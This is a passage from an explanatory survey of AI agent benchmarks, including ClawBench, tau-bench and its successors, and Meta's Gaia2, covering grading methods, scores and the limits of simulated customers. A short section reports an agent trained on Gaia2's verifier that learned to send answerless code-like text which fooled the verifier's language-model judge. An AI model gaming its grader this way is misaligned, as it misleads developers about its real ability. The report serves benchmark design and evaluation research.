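The formula that Trivedi and colleagues applied to multi-hop questions also applies here, with far more steps. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ:

- for 30 steps, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%;
- for 318 steps, 0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

To succeed 74% of the time over 318 steps, this agent would have to cut its error rate from one per 100 steps to about one per 1,000.

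Noticing and fixing mistakes can help an agent as much as making far fewer of them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes half of them, errors remain on 0.5% of steps, and its chance of finishing 318 steps is about 20% (0.995³¹⁸). If it fixes nine out of ten, that chance rises to 73%, almost the same as the original agent's chance on 30 steps.

Simular describes a vaccination task from OSWorld 2.0 in which two agents failed to notice their own mistakes. The patient's record showed three hepatitis B doses, but the third had come only 40 days after the second, and the rules required at least eight weeks. Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked the course as complete and never booked the extra dose the patient needed. GPT-5.6 Sol typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" when the record had "Jeniffer". The booking site accepted the name and showed it on the confirmation page, but the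 agent never compared it with the record. Simular chose this example to promote its own agent, which passed, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

XLANG Lab found that agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them. This suggests they rarely check their work, but it doesn't show what share of their errors they fixed, because closing a wrong window takes one click and redoing a spreadsheet may take fifty.

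The formula is a rough guide for other reasons. Errors aren't independent, since an agent that misreads a rule may apply it wrongly ten times. Many steps, such as waiting for a page to load, are harmless. The number of steps depends partly on the agent. In the launch results, GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many tool calls as Opus 4.7 and finished almost the same share of tasks. Opus 4.8 finished slightly more tasks when it made 482 calls than when it made 191.

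An agent can score higher when it is allowed more steps. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. Some tasks need more than 15 steps, and a higher limit also gives an agent time to try again.

Results on OSWorld 2.0 get worse as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab plotted completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Length may not explain the whole decline, because longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

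Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that the models' average partial score was below 30%. Many of these hard tasks require quick reactions or careful visual checks.

### Copied websites and live ones

A copied website stays the same from one trial to the next, and the grader can read its database. XLANG Lab also chose copies to avoid layouts that change and systems that block bots, though agents working for real users have to deal with both.

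Zhang and colleagues built ClawBench to test agents on live websites. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites, including making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. GAIA had left such actions out to avoid spamming real sites. ClawBench includes them but blocks the last step:

1. A person completes the task while software records the session. The person then identifies the web request that would make the action final, such as the one that places the order.
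2. The agent attempts the same task on the live site. It can search, log in and fill in forms as usual.
3. When the agent presses the final button, software connected to the browser recognizes the request, saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the grader, compares the agent's session and the saved request with the person's. The agent can take a different route, but the important details must match.

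In tests with people, the software blocked the right request on all 153 tasks. It blocks only that request, so the team left out tasks with several irreversible steps. They also left out tasks that needed a code sent to a phone or a payment that couldn't be safely blocked. Unlike in WebArena, the site never receives the request, so the grader can check what the agent tried to submit but not whether the site would have accepted it.

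Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in the same scaffold. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |

ClawBench has 68 tasks that no model completed, although a person had completed every one. Some agents kept trying to get past systems that block bots. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed trials, compared with 64 in successful ones. Others gave up early, and GPT-5.4 averaged 13 calls per task. Many agents filled in the forms and reached the final confirmation but didn't submit them. ClawBench counts this as a failure, but some users might prefer an agent that checks with them before spending their money.

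The benchmark's grader is unreliable at identifying which tasks GPT-5.4 completed. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's trials and 85% of GPT-5.4's. But the grader passed 10 of GPT-5.4's trials and the reviewers passed 13, and their verdicts differed on 23, so the two never passed the same trial. GPT-5.4's score is low whether it is based on the grader's verdicts or the reviewers'.

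Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, more than twice its ClawBench score. Zhang and colleagues present gaps like this as evidence that success in controlled environments doesn't carry over to the real web. But the tasks, scaffolds and graders also differ, so the live sites may explain only part of the gap. Running the same tasks on a site and on a copy of it would show more clearly how much the live site matters.

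A live test is also hard to repeat, because a site may change between one model's test in April and another's in December. Copies are therefore better for measuring whether a new model has improved, while live sites are better for finding obstacles that the copies leave out.

### Code and the command line

Software is well suited to end-state checks because programmers already write tests for it. In SWE-bench (2023), an agent receives a copy of a real software project and a report of a problem, and edits the code. The grader then runs tests that the original code failed and tests that it passed, to check that the agent fixed the problem without breaking anything else. In Terminal-Bench, an agent does jobs on the command line, by typing instructions to a computer, and scripts check the files or programs it leaves behind. Leading models have nearly solved SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of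 500 SWE-bench problems. Claude Fable 5 scores about 95%, according to figures in gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. Terminal-Bench's developers have released harder versions as scores have risen, so a score means little without the version number. The best score on version 2.1 was 88.0% in June 2026, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026). Snorkel AI reported a best score of 43.5% on version 3.0, which has 74 tasks, in August, and 71.2% on version 4.1 by December.

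## How are agents tested on tool calls and conversations?

A customer service agent usually works by calling tools, such as one that cancels an order, rather than by using a screen. It has to ask the customer for most of the information it needs. The simplest tests of this work check one tool call at a time. Harder tests check which records the agent changed, or have it talk to a simulated customer.

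### Checking a single call

The best-known test of single calls is the one that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Suppose a user asks for a three-day forecast for Oslo in Celsius, and the model has a function called get_forecast. The reference call is:

get_forecast(city="Oslo", days=3, unit="celsius")

BFCL's grader turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form that separates the function's name from its arguments and ignores spacing. It then checks the name, the arguments and the type of each value. This lets it accept a call with reordered arguments or an extra space, which a string comparison would reject. A call with days="3" fails because "3" in quotation marks is text and the function needs a number. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that the items in a list must be in the right order,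 and that if a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole question.

BFCL can also run the call, which *APIGen* (2024) describes as a step beyond checking its syntax. Results from web services can change over time, as a weather forecast does from day to day, so for those calls the grader checks that the response is valid and has the right structure.

Sometimes a model should not make a call. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), BFCL has tasks in which none of the functions fits the request, and others in which a function or a necessary argument is missing. If the user in the example had not named a city, the model should have asked for one.

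By 2025, Patil and colleagues had found that leading models excelled at single calls but had trouble with memory and long tasks. A correct call is only a small part of most jobs. To cancel order 1041 in the shop described earlier, an agent has to find out that 1041 is the right order, make the call, check whether the tool returned an error, and avoid canceling anything else. A grader that checks only the call can't detect mistakes in the other steps, and it may reject an agent that reached the same result with different calls.

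### Checking everything that changed

AppWorld and ToolSandbox, both from 2024, give an agent a set of simulated apps whose contents change as it works. Froger and colleagues modeled Gaia2's simulated phone partly on these two tests.

AppWorld compares the apps' entire databases before and after the trial, checking for unwanted changes as well as the ones the user asked for. Suppose a user wants to split a $60 internet bill with two roommates. The agent should create two payment requests for $20 each. If it also sends a request to a former roommate or deletes the email with the bill, it fails. This comparison catches damage that the shop's grader, which checked only three orders, would have missed, but it works only if the researchers control every app.

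ToolSandbox also checks what happens during a task. It defines milestones, which are events that should happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Suppose a user asks an agent to text Maria, but the phone's mobile service is off. One milestone is turning the service on, and the next is sending the message to Maria's number. If Maria is not in the contacts, the agent should ask for her number, and texting an invented number is a minefield.

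Milestones show how far a failed agent got. Minefields can catch harm that a final check would miss. For example, an agent might send a private message to the wrong person and then delete it, which would leave the phone looking as it should.

### τ-bench

In AppWorld's bill example, the user gives the whole task at the start. Real customers often leave out an order number, change their minds or ask for something the company doesn't allow. *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench") is a test built around such conversations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created it at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. The name refers to the interaction of a tool, an agent and a user.

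τ-bench launched with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each has four parts:

- A database holds customers, orders or flights. The agent can't see it directly.
- Tools let the agent look up records or change them. The airline agent can, for example, search for flights, book one or cancel a reservation.
- A written policy sets out what the agent may do. The agent gets the whole policy in its prompt.
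- A language model plays the customer. It follows hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want, and it can't see the agent's tool calls.

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain certain information, such as the amount of a refund. The score is the product of the two checks:

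r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both. It can word its messages freely and look up any number of records within a limit of 30 actions.

This comparison is fair only if each task has one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one trial and a credit card in the next, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trajectories, and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity.

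### A refund that the policy forbids

This invented example uses τ-bench's real airline policy, in which the date is always May 15, 2024. A customer without elite status booked an economy flight on May 10 and didn't buy travel insurance. Their meeting has been called off, so they want to cancel the flight and get a refund. Their hidden instructions tell them to argue, turn down any alternative that costs money, and give up if the agent keeps refusing.

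1. The customer asks for a refund. The agent asks for their user ID, the reservation number and the reason, as the policy requires.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and finds the booking date, the cabin class and the lack of insurance.
3. It goes through the rules. A customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, but five days have passed. They can cancel if the airline canceled the flight, but it didn't. Business passengers can always cancel, but this is an economy ticket. An insured passenger can cancel for health or weather reasons, but this one has no insurance.
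4. The agent explains that it can't cancel the flight.
5. The customer says they have flown with the airline for years and that another employee promised a refund. The agent still refuses, because neither point is among the policy's grounds for canceling.
6. The customer gives up. The grader finds the database unchanged, as expected, and the agent passes.

The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules. If the agent had given in at step 5, the tool would have canceled the reservation and the agent would have failed the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately left some rules unchecked, but the software enforces others, such as a ban on paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile.

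An unchanged database is weak evidence that the agent understood the policy, because an agent that refused immediately, without looking anything up, would also pass. On tasks that require a change, an agent can pass without asking the customer to confirm, even though the policy requires it. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a passing score may not be enough to prove success.

The example also shows why the instructions have to be so specific. Under the policy, a customer can move any reservation to business class by paying the difference, and business passengers can always cancel. An agent could therefore suggest upgrading and then canceling, which would get the customer a refund without breaking a written rule. But the final database would no longer match the expected one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole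 in the policy, even though its solution was better for the customer.

### Where the first agents failed

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 τ-bench tests, completed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task.

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail trials by GPT-4o. They blamed four on mistakes in the customer's instructions and the other 36 on the agent. In about 55% of these 36, the agent called a tool with a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made the wrong decision, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

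In one of the wrong decisions, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. Both items were eligible, and the agent failed only because the policy allows one exchange per order, a rule that few people would guess. The agent should have collected both items before making the exchange, but it exchanged only one, which made the second exchange impossible.

The team removed the written policy from the prompt to see how much agents relied on it. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense is therefore enough for most of the retail tasks GPT-4o could do, and the airline tasks better test whether an agent follows unfamiliar rules. GPT-3.5 probably made little use of the policy, since it scored about 10% on the airline tasks with or without it.

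### τ²-bench: when the customer has to act

τ-bench's customers can only talk. A person whose phone has lost its connection also has to check settings and restart things, and the support agent can't do it for them. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for using it.

Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data because their phone is in airplane mode and their account doesn't allow roaming. The agent can turn on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, and they won't think of it unless the agent asks. The agent has to work out what to check, ask the customer in words they understand, and use the answer to decide what to do next. At the end, the grader checks that the phone has a working connection.

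A program builds these tasks from small faults, such as "airplane mode is on". Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that fix it, and a test of whether the fix worked. The program combines faults into larger problems and confirms that each problem remains until someone has taken every necessary action. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. This method takes much less work than writing tasks by hand, and the answers are more reliable. But all the tasks come from 15 groups of faults, so a developer who trains an agent on similar problems could cover most of them.

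GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. To find out why telecom was harder, Barres and colleagues gave the agent control of the phone and removed the customer. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 percentage points. The score of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, started at 42% and rose by 25 points.

The paper concludes that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck, more so than reasoning, but its results support a weaker claim. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of the tasks when it worked with a customer and about 48% when it worked alone, so the conversation alone can't explain most of its failures. o4-mini failed 58% and 33%, respectively. These differences may overstate the customer's effect, because the agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the conditions for success.

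Long repairs were difficult in either case. With a customer, both models scored close to zero on problems that needed more than seven actions.

### τ³-bench: when the policy is hard to find

A bank's rules may fill hundreds of documents, though a policy that fits in a prompt is more convenient for researchers. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a banking domain with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, which the agent has to search during the conversation. Some of the agent's tools appear only in these documents, so it can't use those tools until it finds the right document.

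The average task in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, involves 18.6 relevant documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The policies for these requests affect each other, so an agent that takes steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state.

At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave agents the relevant documents instead of making them search, the best score was still only about 40%. Applying the documents correctly was therefore a larger part of the difficulty than finding them.

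GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% in Sierra's tests while making fewer than half as many searches per task (9.1, compared with 19.4). Better models wrote more precise queries and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Many weaker models did everything the customer asked but failed because they also took actions the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card.

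### First and latest scores

The table compares early scores in each domain with the highest recent ones. The recent scores for retail and airline come from AnotherWrapper's tracking pages *tau-bench Retail* and *tau2-bench Airline*, both from August 2026. The telecom score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, and the banking score from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*.

| Domain | Early score | Recent high score |
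|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76.5% (LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601) |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The telecom domain is saturated. A score of 99.3% on its 114 tasks means that an agent fails less than one task per run on average. Little more than a year earlier, the best models failed half the tasks.

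Progress in retail and airline is harder to measure because the tasks have changed. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the current release includes more than 75 corrections to these two domains, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had known faults. Some of the improvement since 2024 may therefore come from corrections to the tasks. The trackers also rely on scores that developers choose to publish, so newer models may be missing. Sierra says leading models now routinely score above 80% in all three of the older domains.

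In banking, the next two models scored 50.7% and 50.5%. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across the four domains, which leaves roughly 100 for banking. With that few tasks, a 51% score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the top three models are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so differences in setup may explain part of the rise from Sierra's 37.4%.

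### Many tools from many companies

In all of these benchmarks, researchers wrote the tools for the test. An AI office assistant might instead use a calendar from one company, a code repository from another and a payment system from a third. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to such services. Each service runs a program called a server, which gives the agent a list of its tools, describing what each one does and which arguments it takes. Froger and colleagues cite several benchmarks built on MCP.

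Choosing the right tool is harder when an agent has a large collection of real tools than when it has a short list. If a company connects 20 servers with 15 tools each, and each description takes 200 tokens, the descriptions put 60,000 tokens ahead of the request. Several tools may also do nearly the same thing. For example, one may search email, another files, and a third both.

Real tools can also return long outputs. A test designer can make a tool return just the record the agent needs, while a real search may return thousands of records that the agent has to filter without losing track of the task. The banking domain poses a similar difficulty because an agent can't easily consider 698 documents at once.

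Real tools also change. If a company renames an argument from "date" to "start_date", an agent that reads the new description will make the right call, but a grader that compares it with an old reference call will mark it wrong. Checking the final records instead would avoid this, but researchers usually can't read or reset another company's live database.

### What simulated customers make possible

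Running τ-bench's 165 conversations with human customers would mean recruiting and briefing people again for every new model. A simulated customer is always available, and in the retail domain it cost only $0.23 per conversation in 2024, compared with $0.38 for the agent. Researchers can also repeat a task dozens of times with the same facts hidden from the agent.

The simulated customer also lets researchers test whether an agent asks the right questions, because the customer has information that the agent lacks. A fixed list of messages couldn't do this, since the next message on the list wouldn't answer an unexpected question.

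### What they distort

Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each conversation in a sample for places where the customer broke its instructions, misused a tool or said something unnatural. An error is critical if it makes the task impossible for the agent.

| Domain | Conversations with any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
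| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

Critical errors occurred in 13% of airline conversations, so even a perfect agent could complete only about 87% of those tasks. The same calculation gives limits of 88% for retail and 94% for telecom. Agents have since scored above both, so these errors must have become less common. Developers have corrected tasks, and some now use better models to play the customer. The telecom limit was also uncertain because it was based on critical errors in three of 50 conversations.

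Telecom had fewer errors because the simulated phone constrains the customer. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks with a tool and reports the result instead of making up an answer that fits a written description.

The model that plays the customer may also affect the score. τ-bench used GPT-4, τ²-bench used GPT-4.1, and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. A simulated customer who forgets an instruction or accepts a bad suggestion can make the same agent look worse. In one τ-bench trial, the customer wanted a less bright lamp but approved the wrong one on the agent's recommendation, without checking its features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers do this too, and that a good agent should be able to handle it.

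An agent's performance also depends on the customer's personality. Barres and colleagues invented two customers, a patient 41-year-old office administrator and a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents generally did better with the administrator. When the customer had no described personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. An average score therefore doesn't show how an agent's performance varies between customers. Two invented characters are also too few to represent a company's customers.

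None of these checks compares simulated customers with real ones. The annotators judged whether the model had followed its instructions, and a model could follow them perfectly while being more patient, more articulate or easier to persuade than most people. The simulated customers also type rather than speak. Sierra's *τ-voice* runs 278 of the same customer service tasks as spoken conversations, which gives some idea of what typed conversations leave out. Text agents without extended reasoning completed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% when Sierra added accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Often the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address, so it couldn't verify the customer's identity and continue with the task.

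These callers are also simulated, so the results show that how a customer communicates affects agents' performance, but they don't show how well agents would do with real callers. Measuring that would require people to play the customer, with the same tasks, agents, and database check. Researchers could then compare the agents' scores and rankings across the two settings to see how far to trust the simulated scores.

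## How does Gaia2 test agents in a changing environment?

τ-bench's simulated customers wait as long as the agent needs. If a model spends four minutes choosing its next tool call, no flight sells out in the meantime. In *ARE*, the September 2025 paper that introduced Gaia2, Meta's researchers object that τ-bench and SWE-bench pause the world while the agent works. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, has events of its own, such as customers' purchases. But its clock moves only when the agent acts, and the agent gets the new events in one batch each simulated morning. An agent can therefore do well on all three without racing a clock that runs while it thinks.

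The objection matters more for a personal assistant, which may well get a new email while it is booking a cab, than for a coding agent, whose software project rarely changes while it works on a bug. The gap has also narrowed since 2025, because some OSWorld 2.0 tasks include messages that arrive partway through.

### A phone with its own clock

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a simulator that Meta released with it. The agent uses 101 tools to operate a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, a shop and a cab service. The phone comes in ten versions, each with the messages, contacts and appointments of a different invented person, such as a retired French physics professor. Each version holds roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of data, not counting files, so an agent normally has to search for what it needs.

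The simulator works like this:

- **Events** are everything that happens on the phone: the agent's tool calls, the user's messages, and outside changes such as a friend's reply. The simulator logs each one with its time.
- A **dependency graph** sets out which events must come before which. An event can happen only after all the events it depends on, and the scenario's author can add a delay, such as one minute after the agent sends an email.
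- **Notifications** tell the agent about some events at the start of its next step. By default, it learns of new emails, messages and canceled rides, but not of new products in the shop. An agent with instructions to buy a pair of shoes as soon as they go on sale has to keep checking.
- The **clock** charges the model for its thinking time. The simulator pauses while the model writes a response, then moves the clock forward by the time the response took. A slow model loses time, but a server failure costs it nothing. When the agent chooses to wait, the simulator skips to the next event, so a wait of several hours takes only minutes to run.

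The clock also stops between turns, after the agent has reported to the user and before the next message or event.

Events outside the agent's control follow a script. In one scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend, Kaida, who then suggests a different property. An annotator wrote her reply in advance, and it would make little sense if the agent had never contacted her, so the simulator normally sends it only if the agent has done the first part correctly. Gaia2 tests whether an agent can react to new information, while τ-bench's customers can respond to whatever the agent says.

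A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote most of the personal data on the phones. The team generated the contacts first and used them to write the emails and appointments, so that the same people appear in every app. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that some inconsistencies remain, and leave them to future work. For example, someone may send messages during a meeting, two people's relationship may differ between apps, or a message may mention a photo that isn't on the phone. The team also points out that developers can connect the simulator to real apps. This helps developers test their own products, but Gaia2's scores still come from phones with invented data. A real inbox has years of duplicates, half-finished threads and private shorthand, so finding the right message there may be harder.

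### The seven splits

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in seven groups, called splits. Annotators wrote 800 of them, 160 for each of the first five splits in the table. The team then selected 160 of the 800 as a smaller set called Gaia2-mini and made two altered versions of each, which account for the other 320.

| Split | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Making many changes | Add one year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
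| Search | Combining facts from several apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
| Ambiguity | Noticing that a request is unclear or impossible | Book yoga at 6 p.m. on each of six days, and ask the user about any conflicts |
| Adaptability | Changing a plan after news arrives | Arrange the viewing with Kaida, and change it if she suggests another property or time |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | Ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody answers within three minutes |
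| Noise | Coping with faults and distractions | The Kaida task, with tools that sometimes fail and unrelated messages |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | The friends task, with other agents in charge of the contacts and chat apps |

The splits overlap, since an agent usually has to search for something before it can act on time. Froger and colleagues tried combining three or more of these skills, but found that the tasks became unnatural and the results hard to interpret.

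Three annotators solved each scenario independently, including the one who wrote it, and a fourth compared their solutions. The team also ran agents on the scenarios. A scenario that agents always passed was probably too easy, and one they always failed might be broken. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the launch announcement, states that people should in principle be able to score 100%, because no scenario needs specialist knowledge, but this figure was not measured, unlike GAIA's 92%.

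### Waiting three minutes for a cab

In the reference solution to the Time example, the agent orders the cab 180 seconds after messaging the colleagues. The grader accepts an order up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Suppose the user is meeting two colleagues, neither of them replies, and the model takes 10 seconds over each step:

| Clock | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The user's request starts the agent |
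| 0:10 | The agent reads today's calendar |
| 0:20 | It finds the colleagues in the chat app |
| 0:30 | It messages the first colleague |
| 0:40 | It messages the second, so the cab order is due at 3:40 |
| 0:50 | It starts waiting for a notification |
| 2:00 | A friend sends an unrelated message, which ends the wait |
| 2:10 | The agent ignores the message and waits another 90 seconds |
| 3:40 | The wait ends, and neither colleague has replied |
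| 3:50 | The agent orders the cab |
| 4:00 | It tells the user what it has done |

The grader accepts cab orders sent between 3:35 and 4:05, so this agent passes. If the model had taken 30 seconds to write the order, the agent would have sent it at 4:10, five seconds too late to pass. A slow model could start writing the order before the three minutes were up, but it might then miss a last-minute reply.

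### How the verifier works

Gaia2 calls its grader a verifier. It ignores everything the agent reads and compares every action that changes something with a reference set of actions:

1. It counts the agent's uses of each tool that makes changes. The counts must match the reference exactly.
2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's and compares the details. An email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the text of a message means the same thing.
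3. It checks the order. Each action must come after the actions it depends on.
4. It checks the timing, if the scenario sets a time.

In the cab example, the agent could have read the calendar ten times or messaged the colleagues in the opposite order, but it had to send the messages before ordering the cab.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labeled as passes or failures. The table compares the verifier with a language model that received all the agent's actions and the grading criteria and decided by itself whether the agent had passed.

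| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A precision of 0.53 means that nearly half of the trajectories the language model passed were failures. Most of the verifier's advantage therefore came from rejecting failed trajectories.

A later check found lower agreement. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, a multilingual edition of the benchmark, compared the original verifier's verdicts with people's on 414 English trajectories. They agreed on 88% and disagreed on about 50 trajectories. The verifier's pass rate was 11 percentage points lower, so in almost all of the disagreements it must have failed work that people accepted. In about 45 of them, fixed rules had decided the verdict without the language model. Gaia2's scores may therefore be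 somewhat too low, though probably not by 11 points for every agent, because the trajectories were not a random sample of current agents' work.

#### One accepted set of actions

An agent can fail the strict count of actions even if it ends up with the right result. Caciolai and colleagues describe an agent that left a guest off a calendar event, then deleted the event and recreated it correctly. It failed because it had made too many changes. Another agent failed for saving the same apartment twice, although the second save didn't change the list of saved apartments. τ-bench, which checks only the final database, would probably have passed both.

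Froger and colleagues defend the stricter method because it separates an agent that gets something right the first time from one that makes a mistake and repairs it. That distinction can matter for safety, since an agent that emails confidential figures to the wrong person cannot undo the harm by then sending them to the right one. But the score also treats harmless mistakes, such as saving the same apartment twice, as complete failures.

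The verifier also accepts only one set of changes for each scenario. An agent that contacts someone through the Messages app will fail if the reference uses the Chats app, even if the person would have been equally happy with either. The annotators therefore had to specify such details in the requests, which makes the requests less natural, as in GAIA.

#### An agent that fooled the verifier

In early experiments, the team used the verifier to train an agent, rewarding it for each pass. On Search tasks, the agent learned to send the user long strings of code-like text that contained no answer. This text caused the language model inside the verifier to accept the messages. The team stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's messages. Developers who train agents with a benchmark's grader need to look for such tricks, because they can raise the score without improving the agent.

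### The first results

Froger and colleagues ran every model three times in the same ReAct scaffold. These are some of the models' 2025 scores, in percent. "High", "low" and "minimal" refer to how much reasoning GPT-5 could do.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
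| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |

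GPT-5 (high) had the best overall score but led only four of the seven splits. The overall score is a plain average of the splits, so a developer who needs an agent for one kind of work should look at the score for that split. Cost and speed also differed among models with similar scores. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 (low) had nearly the same overall score, but Sonnet was much faster and cost about three times as much.

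### Thinking time and deadlines

GPT-5's Execution score rose from 31.9% to 69.2% between the minimal and high reasoning settings, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to zero.

To find out how much of this was due to speed, the team reran the Time scenarios with each action taking exactly one simulated second, however long the model had thought. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore solve about a third of these scenarios, but too slowly. It still failed the rest, so speed was only part of the problem.

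Slow reasoning can also be a problem when the task has no deadline, since few people would wait half an hour for an assistant to look up where their friends live. With a 30-minute limit on each run, GPT-5 (high) scored about 10 points lower on Execution and 20 points lower on Search.

A model's Time score depends partly on the company running it. The same model would score higher on faster computers. It could also score lower at busy times, which is why the simulator doesn't count time lost to server failures. When the team tried running the scenarios in real time, scores fell because the companies limited how often the agent could call their models.

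*ARE* recommends agents that adjust their effort, thinking briefly about simple steps and longer about hard ones. Hugging Face suggests that specialized tools could help too. For example, an agent could set a rule in advance that orders the cab at 3:40 unless a colleague replies. Ordinary software can follow such a rule to the second, however long the model spends thinking about other things. A low Time score is therefore a reason to be careful about giving urgent tasks to a model without such tools, but it is weaker evidence that a product with good timers would handle them badly.

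### Unclear requests

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on Ambiguity scenarios from 20.6% to 51.9%. In one of these scenarios, the user refers to a chat by its title, but several chats have that title. The agent should finish the clear parts of the task and then report the problem. Models often acted on the first interpretation that seemed to work.

The request includes an instruction to report such problems, because users differ in how often they want an assistant to interrupt them. This makes the grading fairer, but the split therefore does not test whether an agent would ask without being told to. It also does not test whether the agent would use the answer correctly, because the scenario ends with the agent's question.

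### Noise

In the Noise split, each tool call has a 10% chance of failing, and about ten irrelevant events, such as new emails or products, happen per minute. The simulator also changes some tools' descriptions and the arguments they take. The correct final actions stay the same, so the team could reuse the reference solutions.

A Noise score makes sense only beside the same model's score on the same 160 scenarios without noise. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27.7% on Noise and 57.9% on Execution, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure the effect of noise. The Noise split includes altered versions of Time and Ambiguity scenarios, which were already hard. Froger and colleagues ran Sonnet on Gaia2-mini at four levels of noise:

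| Noise level | Claude 4 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
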